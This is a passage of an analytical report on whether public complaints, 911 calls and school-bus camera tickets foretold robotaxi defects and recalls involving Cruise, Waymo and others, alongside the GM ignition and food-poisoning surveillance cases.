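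That November, NHTSA considered investigating air bags that failed to open in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal listed 29 crashes and four deaths. One of the agency's investigators argued against it because the two cars drew such complaints at about the same rate as similar models. Disproportionality relies on this kind of comparison, which was misleading here. Air bags fail to open for many reasons, some of them legitimate, so the category was too broad for one defect to stand out. "Engine stops when a knee touches the key" would have been rarer and more distinctive. NHTSA declined to investigate, and the employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008 and was not replaced.

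The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that these lapses were part of a wider pattern. In 2014 one employee screened about 330 complaints a day, with seconds for each, and set aside about 90%. NHTSA ran statistical tests on manufacturers' data but hadn't worked out what results to expect if there were no defects, so its staff couldn't distinguish a real trend from random variation. One of the tests couldn't read the file format that GM had started using in 2012, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

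The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled vehicles between 2003 and the recall, but most of these may have concerned other problems. Even so, the trooper needed only five complaints to identify the failure. The early complaints didn't serve as a warning because they were poorly sorted and got too little review, and a city that collects robotaxi reports without reading them closely could miss a warning for the same reasons.

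Shoppers' reviews have also raised concerns about products before they were recalled. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* gives the example of a reviewer who questioned a faulty adaptor from the pushchair maker Phil & Teds in April 2013, 13 months before the company recalled it. The study found such reviews by working back from known recalls, so it doesn't show how many similar reviews were not followed by a recall.

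### Food poisoning

Food poisoning offers the closest parallel to robotaxi complaints, because residents of many cities report it to 311. New York receives about 3,000 such complaints a year and links about 1% of them to outbreaks. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes how, from July 2012 to March 2013, the city's health department also searched reviews on Yelp.

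Software screened about 294,000 reviews and flagged 893. A specialist read those and found 468 that described a recent illness. Only 15 of the 468 (3%) matched a complaint to 311. The department considered 129 worth investigating but reached only 27 of the reviewers by phone. Those interviews revealed three outbreaks, with 16 illnesses that nobody had reported to the city. Inspectors found several violations at all three restaurants, although they couldn't identify the germs responsible.

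The reviewers had posted within two to five days of their meals, but the department typically took another eight days to contact them. The unreported outbreaks show that 311 alone misses real problems. Finding one can take a lot of work, since there were nearly 300 flagged reviews for each outbreak.

Chicago tried to bring complaints on Twitter into its 311 system. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) reports that software found 2,241 tweets about food poisoning over ten months, and staff judged that 270 described a specific case. Staff replied with a link to a complaint form that fed into 311. The form brought in 193 complaints and led to 133 inspections. Inspectors found a critical or serious violation in 37.6% of these inspections, compared with 37.2% of those prompted by other complaints. The tweets seem to have added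 complaints without lowering their quality, though staff couldn't tell how many of the 193 came from Twitter.

Many restaurants have violations, so these percentages don't prove that the food made anyone ill. A fairer test is whether complaints lead inspectors to worse restaurants than they would otherwise visit. *Evaluating the Implementation of a Twitter-Based Foodborne Illness Reporting Tool* cites earlier research suggesting that complaints do, since inspections prompted by consumers find more serious violations than routine ones.

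Complaints reveal a failure fastest when it affects many people in one place. On 21 August 2015, three people reported illness on the website Iwaspoisoned.com after eating at a Chipotle restaurant in Simi Valley, California. Six more reports followed the next day and 37 the day after, all before the local health department's official announcement, according to *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance*. Anyone reading the reports could see which restaurant to inspect. A software fault in a robotaxi may produce only one complaint each in Austin, Dallas and San Francisco, so none of the three cities would see a pattern.

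## San Francisco's reports of stalled and intruding robotaxis

In late May 2022, managers in San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management began noticing 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes. Some callers described a car that signalled one way while moving the other, or drivers who mounted the pavement to get past a stalled car. By the end of December the city had documented 92 separate incidents, most involving Cruise, according to SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023). The pattern was easier to spot because all the 911 calls went to one dispatch operation instead of being spread across several cities.

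### From 911 calls to a federal investigation

Cruise cars were blocking San Francisco streets before anyone noticed a pattern. On 5 April 2022, one stopped in a lane and blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to a three-alarm fire. On 28 June, 13 Cruise cars stopped on Gough Street, a major one-way road, and blocked several lanes. Staff took hours to move them by hand.

The city told NHTSA about robotaxi incidents by commenting on a request that concerned a different vehicle. General Motors had asked the agency to exempt the Origin, a Cruise vehicle without human controls, from some safety standards. The city's comments of 21 September 2022 covered 28 incidents that people had reported to 911 and 20 that they had posted on social media, according to its later filing (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). On 27 September, the California Public Utilities Commission said it was examining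 several Cruise stoppages from the previous week (The Washington Times, 2022).

On 12 December NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22014), the first formal stage of a federal defect investigation, into Cruise cars that became immobilised or braked inappropriately hard. In the opening notice, available as the AI Incident Database's *ODI Resume* (2022), NHTSA wrote that it had learned of the stoppages from SFMTA, SFCTA, the media and Cruise.

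The investigation began about 28 weeks after managers noticed the calls and 12 weeks after the city's filing. The city's records preceded any formal database only because no database covered stoppages. The SGO required reports of crashes, and California did not adopt its rule on stoppage events until 2024. It is harder to say whether NHTSA acted sooner because of the city, since it might have opened the same case after reading the news or talking to Cruise. But NHTSA had no count of its own and directed readers to the city's reports. The AI Incident Database filed NHTSA's notice under an incident whose title mentions only sudden braking, so a title search for stalled cars would miss it.

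### A sudden rise in reports

San Francisco's (2023) comments on Cruise's application to expand include these counts of reported incidents:

| Month in 2023 | Cruise | Waymo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| February | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| March | 59 | 34 | 93 |
| April | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Such counts tend to grow as late reports arrive. SFist's *SF Says Driverless Car Problems Skyrocketing* (2023), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, later gave 30 incidents for February and 96 for March. It called this an increase of more than 300%, but the increase is 220%. The 2022 figures also grew, from 92 incidents for both companies in the city's January 2023 count to 101 for Cruise alone in its May count, which covered almost the same period. This may be partly because the city had begun to include more than stoppages. An analyst who compares an unfinished month with a complete one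 could therefore miss a real increase.

Cruise's and Waymo's incidents both roughly tripled between February and March. Each company writes its own software, so a new fault in one company's software can't explain both increases. More driving probably contributed, since San Francisco (2023) noted in separate comments on Waymo that the company increased its driverless operations in early 2023. But driving alone would explain the increases only if both companies had roughly tripled their mileage in a month, and the public couldn't check this because the companies sought to keep their detailed data confidential.

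The city was also looking for incidents more actively. Its first list came mainly from 911 calls, but after September 2022 it also tracked reports from transit drivers, firefighters and street crews. The city opposed both companies' plans to expand, which gave staff a reason to record incidents, and press coverage may have encouraged residents to call. The weather also played some part. After a storm brought down power lines on 21 March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and one got tangled in the wires, but the storm can't explain why the total stayed near 90 in April.

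Four fifths of the Cruise incidents with a known time happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. The city couldn't tell whether the cars drove worse in the dark or drove more at night, when Cruise was allowed to carry paying passengers.

The reports were more useful for revealing new kinds of failure than for their monthly totals. The city's first filings were mainly about stalled cars. By the following spring, it also had reports of robotaxis that drove into construction sites and crime scenes, or didn't follow traffic officers' directions. By mid-August 2023 the city had processed 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, and it wrote that the problems were more varied than it had understood. An engineer could design a test from one clear report of a car driving through police tape.

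### Hard braking and the end of the federal case

NHTSA learned about the hard braking from three crash reports that Cruise had filed under the SGO. In each crash, another road user approached quickly from behind, the Cruise car braked hard, and the other road user hit it. All three cars had a human supervisor on board. Residents had little chance to warn of this fault first, because the braking is over in seconds and a driver who stops in time may not realise that the robotaxi had no good reason to brake.

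NHTSA then wrote to Cruise asking for a list of every incident in 2022 in which a car braked at more than 0.4 g (losing nearly 9 mph each second) partly in response to someone who wasn't ahead of it. For each incident, it wanted the coordinates, software version and video. It didn't ask for a similar list of stoppages in that letter, but it reviewed some stoppage data before closing the case.

NHTSA eventually analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2024). Four of the ten involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and caused an injury.

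About one event in 760 therefore led to a crash. If an analyst needed three complaints to recognise the fault, residents would have had to report more than 0.4% of the events for complaints to reveal it sooner, on average, than a crash would. They might not report even that small a share, because each event lasts two seconds and leaves nothing to photograph. The required share is probably higher, because NHTSA's total includes justified braking.

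On 9 August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in its whole US fleet to reduce unexpected braking, a fault that had come to light through crashes. NHTSA closed its investigation 11 days later. The stoppages, which residents had reported early, did not lead to a recall. NHTSA concluded that their risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and how easily others could see it, and that none of the stoppages it reviewed had resulted in a crash or injury. On the closing form, NHTSA cited its review of SGO reports as the reason for the investigation and did not mention the city.

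### Crashes and delayed fire crews

The fire department was concerned about cars interfering with emergency work. In January 2023, firefighters had to smash a Cruise car's window to keep it from driving over their hoses. On 16 May, three Cruise cars blocked the way in and out of Fire Station 36. On 26 July, another drove into the scene of an active fire, and it took 30 minutes to direct the car out. Two days later, a crew needed 17 minutes to clear a Cruise car that had partly blocked a lane beside their truck and ignored their directions. A count of crashes leaves out these incidents, and the people most at risk from a delay may have been several streets away from the car.

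The city also had a report that two private cars collided near Shrader and Oak streets on 10 March 2023 while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car. NHTSA either did not review this stoppage or did not consider the crash a result of it. A crash like this is easy to overlook because the robotaxi may not have touched anything.

The fire department's figures also have gaps. The 30 minutes on 26 July measure how long the robotaxi stayed at the scene, not how much longer the fire burned. To find out whether delays hurt anyone, the department would have to compare the outcomes of obstructed calls with those of similar unobstructed calls. A fair comparison would also need a count of how often human drivers got in the way.

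Delays to passengers are easier to add up. On 30 September 2022, a Cruise car nearly collided with a tram carrying about 140 people and blocked the tracks for seven minutes, delaying the passengers by a total of about 16 hours. No state or federal regulator required a report of the incident.

### Expansion and the pedestrian case

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. San Francisco asked the commission to suspend both approvals. San Francisco (2023) also applied for a rehearing of Waymo's approval, objecting that the commission had imposed no conditions despite evidence of almost 600 incidents. The city had wanted fleets to grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars, as the companies showed they could operate without serious disruption. The commission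 acknowledged continuing challenges with safety and data, which it planned to address through later rules.

The next day, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise first blamed a phone network overloaded by a music festival more than four miles away, then said that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars. It had also attributed the Gough Street jam of June 2022 to connection problems. In March 2023 it told NHTSA that it had made improvements and that nothing on a similar scale had happened since. But city records list incidents involving eight or more Cruise cars on 11 and 12 May, and the North Beach stall followed. In this case, the city's reports helped check whether a repair had worked.

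That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off its streets, and the company later recalled all its vehicles, according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*.

The city's earlier complaints did not describe this failure. Most were about cars that stopped in the wrong place, but this car dragged the woman because it moved when it should have stayed still. NHTSA opened a second investigation, into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two crash reports and two videos posted online. In one video, a Cruise car accelerated into a crossing while two women and two children were walking across. That fault is serious, but it concerns how the car approaches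 pedestrians rather than what it does after hitting one.

NHTSA did not know how many such incidents there had been, and some relevant warnings may never have reached it. Its online vehicle complaint form still required a vehicle identification number, and an SFMTA official told colleagues that the only other obvious option was to phone NHTSA's hotline, "something few people today would do".

The complaints did support a more general argument that Cruise wasn't ready for a large and rapid expansion. If the commission had accepted it, fewer Cruise cars would have been on the road and any serious crash would have been less likely. But the city made the same argument about Waymo, which also drew dozens of reports a month. In the 2026 comparison by Teoh and colleagues, driverless Waymos had far fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The commission could not have told from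 the complaints which company was the greater risk, and San Francisco itself wrote that it could not effectively compare them.

Crash reports weakly suggested a difference in safety between Cruise and Waymo. Using federal crash reports and state mileage data, SFCTA calculated that Cruise had four injury crashes in about 790,000 miles between June and November 2022, while Waymo had two in 1.9 million. Some of those miles were driven with a safety driver on board. The crash counts are also small. If the two companies had been equally safe, there would still have been about a 6% chance of Cruise having at least four of the six crashes.

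### The hotline failure of June 2025

A closer forerunner of the December 2025 power cut came on 8 June 2025. While running its emergency operations centre, San Francisco sent robotaxi companies several messages to avoid certain areas. According to SFMTA, calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline brought no effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

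In December, dispatchers called the same hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was still waiting 21 minutes after the city first asked the companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo was blocking a fire crew. The mayor again had to contact the company.

The two events match well because in both, Waymo failed to respond promptly on the same hotline while the city was managing an emergency. The lead time was a little over six months. No formal database covered unanswered calls, so the city's records of them may have been the only ones outside the company.

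However, SFMTA described the June failure in a February 2026 filing, after the power cut, so the failure may have stood out only in hindsight. The agency gave no figures for emergencies in which Waymo answered promptly. The June calls also did not indicate that Waymo's cars would stall at dark traffic lights.

In August 2023, after the North Beach stall, the city had already urged NHTSA to investigate how driverless cars would cope with power cuts, failed traffic lights and overloaded phone networks. It had an example from 3 August, when a Cruise car reportedly blocked traffic for about 30 minutes at Scott and Oak streets, where a nearby fire had put the traffic lights out. This was 28 months before Waymo's cars stalled. It involved another company's software, and a disaster planner could have foreseen the danger without any complaints, but it was still a good reason to test what a large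 fleet would do when many traffic lights failed at once.

### Construction sites in 2023 and 2026

San Francisco reported robotaxis in construction sites three years before Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems that might enter such sites on freeways. The events look similar in outline:

| Date | Company and place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2023 | Waymo, San Francisco street | A car drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working |
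| 17 May 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco street | A car entered a work zone, stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of it, and later came back twice |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Waymo, Phoenix freeways | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May 2026 | Waymo, Bay Area freeways | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

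The recall filing, published by NHTSA, suggests that the freeway failures only partly match the trench incident. Waymo gave two causes. Failure to recognise the construction zone might also explain the trench incident, but too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards could not, because that car was on a city street. Another difference is that the car at the trench stopped, whereas the danger on the freeways was that cars kept going. Waymo had started installing the recalled generation of its system by March 2022, but it had three years after the trench incident to change the software.

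The city therefore doesn't deserve credit for 39 months of lead time, but the 2023 reports gave Waymo and its regulators good reason to test how the cars handled construction zones before letting them onto freeways.

Waymo said it had identified the freeway problem itself, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, and it mentioned no outside complaint in its recall filing. It decided on the recall on 8 June 2026 and reported it on 12 June, the date given in NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

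The closest warning of the Bay Area incursions was in Waymo's own records of six events in Phoenix, five of which occurred on 19 April. Its safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. Four weeks later, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones.

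## Austin's school bus cameras

The Austin Independent School District also had good records when Waymo's cars began passing school buses. All 519 of its buses have cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until it moves again.

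The cameras don't depend on a witness to call, as Austin's 311 log does. Software picks out apparent violations, and staff at the camera company, BusPatrol, discard those that don't appear to break the law. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that district police make the final decision and mail a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. For a robotaxi, that owner is Waymo LLC.

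### Tickets that nobody compared

The cameras recorded a Waymo illegally passing a bus in the first week of the school year, which began on 19 August 2025. By 29 October the district had counted 12 violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Assistant chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had not reported any of them to the district's police.

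The police approved each ticket, but apparently nobody compared them. The district mailed more than 6,700 tickets between August and late November, and only about one in 350 involved a Waymo. Sorting the tickets by owner would probably have exposed the company, because about 98% of people ticketed that semester received only one. Rental companies might also have stood out, but a clerk could have quickly told them apart from Waymo.

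Waymo also received the tickets, and Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the company must have known what its cars were doing because it paid each ticket on time. In late October, however, the district was still asking Waymo to pay seven $300 fines, a total of $2,100. Payment also shows only that someone at Waymo handled the tickets, and that person may not have been an engineer.

The Austin district began reviewing its own footage for a pattern after a phone video of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta spread widely online. On 22 September, the Waymo came out beside the bus, paused, then drove around the front and down the left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the other side. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from there.

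The video also prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. NHTSA's opening notice gives the reason as "Media Reports" and lists one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The Austin district did have several on video.

### How much lead time was lost

The district's totals give the number of violations on some dates. The figures for 22 September and 17 October are estimates that assume the first 12 violations were evenly spread.

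| Date | Event | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo passes a school bus in Atlanta | About 6 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens PE25013 | About 10 |
| 29 October | The district writes to Waymo | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo replies and begins its software update | 14 |
| 17 November | Waymo completes the update | 19 |

The first recording came about eight weeks before NHTSA opened its investigation and ten weeks before the district wrote to Waymo. Three tickets might have revealed a pattern that one would not. At the average pace of the first 12 violations, the third would have come in early September, more than two weeks before the Atlanta event and about six weeks before the investigation. Processing the footage would have taken some of that time. Between 18 and 20 November, for example, the district learned of three violations that were at least four days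 old.

Waymo's account of the fault shortens the lead. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what others will do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes drove on because its software classed it as being in the way. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and the first related ticket to 25 September. For this fault, then, the tickets began three days after the Atlanta event but three weeks before the federal investigation.

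If Waymo is right, the violations in August had some other cause. The company linked only 12 tickets to the fault, so at least seven of the district's first 19 violations need another explanation. The early tickets would still have been useful, because an engineer trying to explain them would have been studying how the cars behaved around school buses just as the faulty release reached most of the fleet.

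None of these events involved a collision, so Waymo had nothing to report under the SGO. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Austin violations draws on a Reuters story from early December, about 15 weeks after the first violation. The bus cameras began recording violations well before that story, but a bystander with a phone in Atlanta still got the authorities' attention first.

### An update and a recall

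On 30 October, the day after the district's letter, a safety committee at Waymo decided to fix the software before the next regular release. Waymo's engineers had found the fault that month through the company's own monitoring, while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. It isn't clear whether the letter hurried the decision.

Waymo wrote back on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates", which the district took to mean the updates were already in place. The cameras then recorded five more violations. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD (2025) complained to the company on 20 November that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

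The footage is stronger evidence for the complaint about speed than for the one about whether the updates worked. Waymo began installing the new software on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The last of the five violations happened on 14 November, so all five cars may still have had the old version. The district would have needed each car's software version to find out.

The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

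The letter had more effect in Washington. On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in an email to Waymo and asked whether it planned a recall. Eight days later Waymo's safety board decided to issue one, and on 10 December the company filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. The sequence suggests that the footage helped turn a routine software update into a formal recall, although Waymo's filing doesn't mention NHTSA's question.

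The recall brought no new software, because its remedy was the update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* counts the update and the recall as two failed attempts to fix the fault, so it seems to count one repair twice.

### Testing the repair

After 17 November, every car had the new software, so any further violation would be evidence that the software had not fully fixed the problem. The next violation came on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

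In early December the district tried to help by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for a four-hour test. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December, and on 12 and 14 January 2026. Education Week (2026) reported that on 19 December a Waymo moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to the bus.

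These six violations show that the update didn't end the problem, but it's harder to tell whether it helped. Before the update, the cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week. The six came in a little over eight weeks, about half the old rate per calendar week. But if schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, and six or fewer would happen by chance about a third of the time. Waymo's January claim of "material improvement" may have been true, but the district's footage couldn't confirm it.

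In early March, the Texas Tribune reported a total of 25 tickets, so the one for 14 January seems to have been the last until then. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded about ten more by then. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Waymo may have changed its software again, given its remote staff better instructions or kept its cars away from the buses.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

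The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, has studied the 12 January violation closely and gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth human driver passed while the Waymo waited. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

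On video, this incident looks much like the fault in the recall, because in both cases a car stops for a school bus and then drives on too early. But here a person had told the software that the bus's signals were off. The November update was meant to stop the software from considering whether the car was in the way, so it could not have prevented this mistake. An analyst who had only the bus's video would reasonably have counted the incident as evidence that the update had failed.

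The video also can't show why the assistant was wrong or why the software needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question or answered in a hurry. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

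Footage can still show that an explanation is incomplete. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the Waymo didn't visibly stop or even slow down. A fault that makes a waiting car set off too soon wouldn't explain that. NewsNation's description supports him. Some cars drove past the first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus before reaching the second, while others stopped briefly and then went around. Using only the footage, an engineer could distinguish at least these two behaviours, and would have good reason to look for more than one cause.

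### Waymo and human drivers

Human drivers committed almost all of the violations. By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets, 24 of them to Waymo. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that drivers across the country illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year.

Comparing these totals favors Waymo because it had few cars in Austin. Koopman estimated its fleet there at about 200, which gives 12 tickets per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. His comparison is biased against Waymo, because a robotaxi drives for much of the day while a private car is mostly parked. The mileage and fleet size in NHTSA's opening notice imply that each Waymo covered about 1,000 miles a week. If that is four or five times as far as a typical private car, Waymo's ticket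 rate per mile was two to three times the human rate.

Even that estimate is rough, because miles are a poor measure of exposure to school buses. A fair rate would be:

violations ÷ encounters with a stopped school bus that the vehicle could have passed

The last condition matters because a driver stuck behind a stopped car has no chance to break the law. In its information request of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer would supply most of the denominator for Waymo's violation rate. For human drivers, the district would have to keep footage of ordinary bus stops as well as violations, and count how many drivers stopped. Both rates should cover the same streets, hours and weeks, with separate figures for Waymo before and after the update.

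Waymo said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Outsiders can't check this claim without knowing how many times the cars encountered school buses.

Pickford instead compared how often drivers reoffended. He said few drivers got a second ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". The 98% figure makes human drivers look a little better than they are, since anyone first ticketed in December had little time to get another ticket that semester. Waymo's fleet also covers as much ground as hundreds of private cars, so it would get several tickets even if it drove as well as people do. But his main point holds, because a fine doesn't by itself change the software that drives the whole fleet.

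Violations in the district may not have fallen at all. The district told Ekbatani that they had dropped from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, but the lower figure seems to cover only August to January.

### The federal investigations since January

The NTSB investigation, opened on 23 January 2026, covers the East Oltorf Street violation and the others in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

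NHTSA has closed PE25013 and replaced it with RQ26006, a recall query, which investigates whether a recall remedy worked. The query opened on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA will examine what caused the incidents and has not yet concluded that the remedy was inadequate.

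In Austin the pattern was reversed, with 19 tickets for violations before the update was finished and six for violations after it. If NHTSA's count includes those 19, it must include at least 20 later incidents, most of which were not among the Austin tickets reported by March. NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps Waymo's own count and the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The later incidents may have happened in other cities, or in places where only the car's own sensors recorded them. Anyone following only Austin's tickets could have concluded by March that the problem was nearly solved.

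Koopman thinks most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on observers. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, but a city without cameras might record none no matter how its robotaxis behaved. This also limits what we can conclude from Waymo's statement in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that time.

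## What prompts federal investigations, and whether minor reports predict serious harm

A news report prompted NHTSA's school bus investigation, although Austin's cameras had already recorded several similar violations. NHTSA gives the reason for each investigation in the "Prompted By" field of its summary form. The table shows that field for 11 cases about automated driving. Three concern Tesla's driver-assistance software (Level 2, or L2), which a human driver has to supervise. The rest concern robotaxis, some of which had a safety driver on board. A VOQ (vehicle owner questionnaire) is a complaint to NHTSA.

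| Opened | Company and problem | "Prompted By" | Evidence at opening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Tesla: unexpected braking (PE22002) | L2 VOQ review | 314 complaints | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| December 2022 | Cruise: hard braking and stoppages (PE22014) | SGO Report Review | 3 crashes, plus reports of stoppages | Recall, August 2024 |
| October 2023 | Cruise: too little caution around pedestrians (PE23018) | SGO and social media reports | 4 incidents, 2 of them crashes | Closed January 2025 |
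| May 2024 | Zoox: sudden braking (PE24015) | SGO Review | 2 crashes | Recall, March 2025 |
| May 2024 | Waymo: hitting objects, breaking traffic laws (PE24016) | Incident reports | 17 crashes, 5 other incidents | Closed July 2025, after two recalls |
| October 2024 | Tesla: crashes in poor visibility (PE24031) | SGO Incident Reports | Several crashes | First stage closed March 2026, still under investigation in September |
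| October 2025 | Tesla: running red lights, wrong lanes (PE25012) | VOQs, SGO reports and media reports | 58 reports, including 14 crashes | Still under investigation in September 2026 |
| October 2025 | Waymo: passing a school bus (PE25013) | Media Reports | 1 incident, no crash | Replaced by a recall query, November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Waymo: hitting a child near a school (PE26001) | SGO Report | 1 crash | None announced |
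| May 2026 | Avride: unsafe lane changes, failing to avoid obstacles (PE26003) | SGO crash reports | 16 crashes | Recall, 2026 |
| October 2026 | Tesla robotaxis: speeding in school zones (DP26010) | Defect Petition | 1 complaint, 3 videos, no crash | Petition under review |

Eight of the 11 cases drew at least partly on crash reports that companies filed under the SGO, and five cite only those reports. In September 2026, NHTSA opened another case after crashes involving comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars had run into stopped vehicles.

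The field lists VOQs in only two cases, both about Teslas. A Tesla's owner is usually in the car when it drives badly, knows its identification number and wants it fixed. A robotaxi belongs to the company that runs it, so people who see it drive badly have less reason to contact a vehicle regulator. No entry mentions a city or 311.

Still, three of the cases began without a crash. The newest started with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media videos as supporting evidence. The amended SGO also states that NHTSA will consider incidents that aren't crashes and may investigate them.

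### One crash near a school, and five incidents without one

A single crash can prompt a federal investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its SGO report on 28 January. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January too, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is examining whether the car was careful enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries and says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The crash happened 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

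Waymo reported that crash almost as soon as any resident could have. But residents can report cars that drive too fast near schools before one hits a child, as the petitioner did about Tesla.

NHTSA's investigation of Waymo, PE24016, began with 17 crashes and five harmless incidents. The crashes included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA found the other five incidents in public sources, and they included Waymo vehicles driving into construction zones or in the wrong lane with traffic approaching. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists no injuries for any of the 22. Investigators then asked Waymo for all similar incidents since July 2021, the number of complaints it had received, and how it first learned of each incident (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, 2024). The answers would show how often a complaint reached Waymo before its own staff noticed the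 problem.

NHTSA's Waymo investigation had grown to 367 reports by the time it closed, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency took no further action, citing its analysis and two Waymo recalls, one of them after a collision with a utility pole (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

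In its 2024 letter, NHTSA had also asked about driving in construction zones and about cars that ignored people directing traffic. About two years later, in 2026, Waymo issued recalls for both kinds of behaviour. The faults may differ from those NHTSA had asked about, particularly as the construction-zone recall concerned freeways, but closing the case evidently didn't resolve either problem.

### What the tally leaves out

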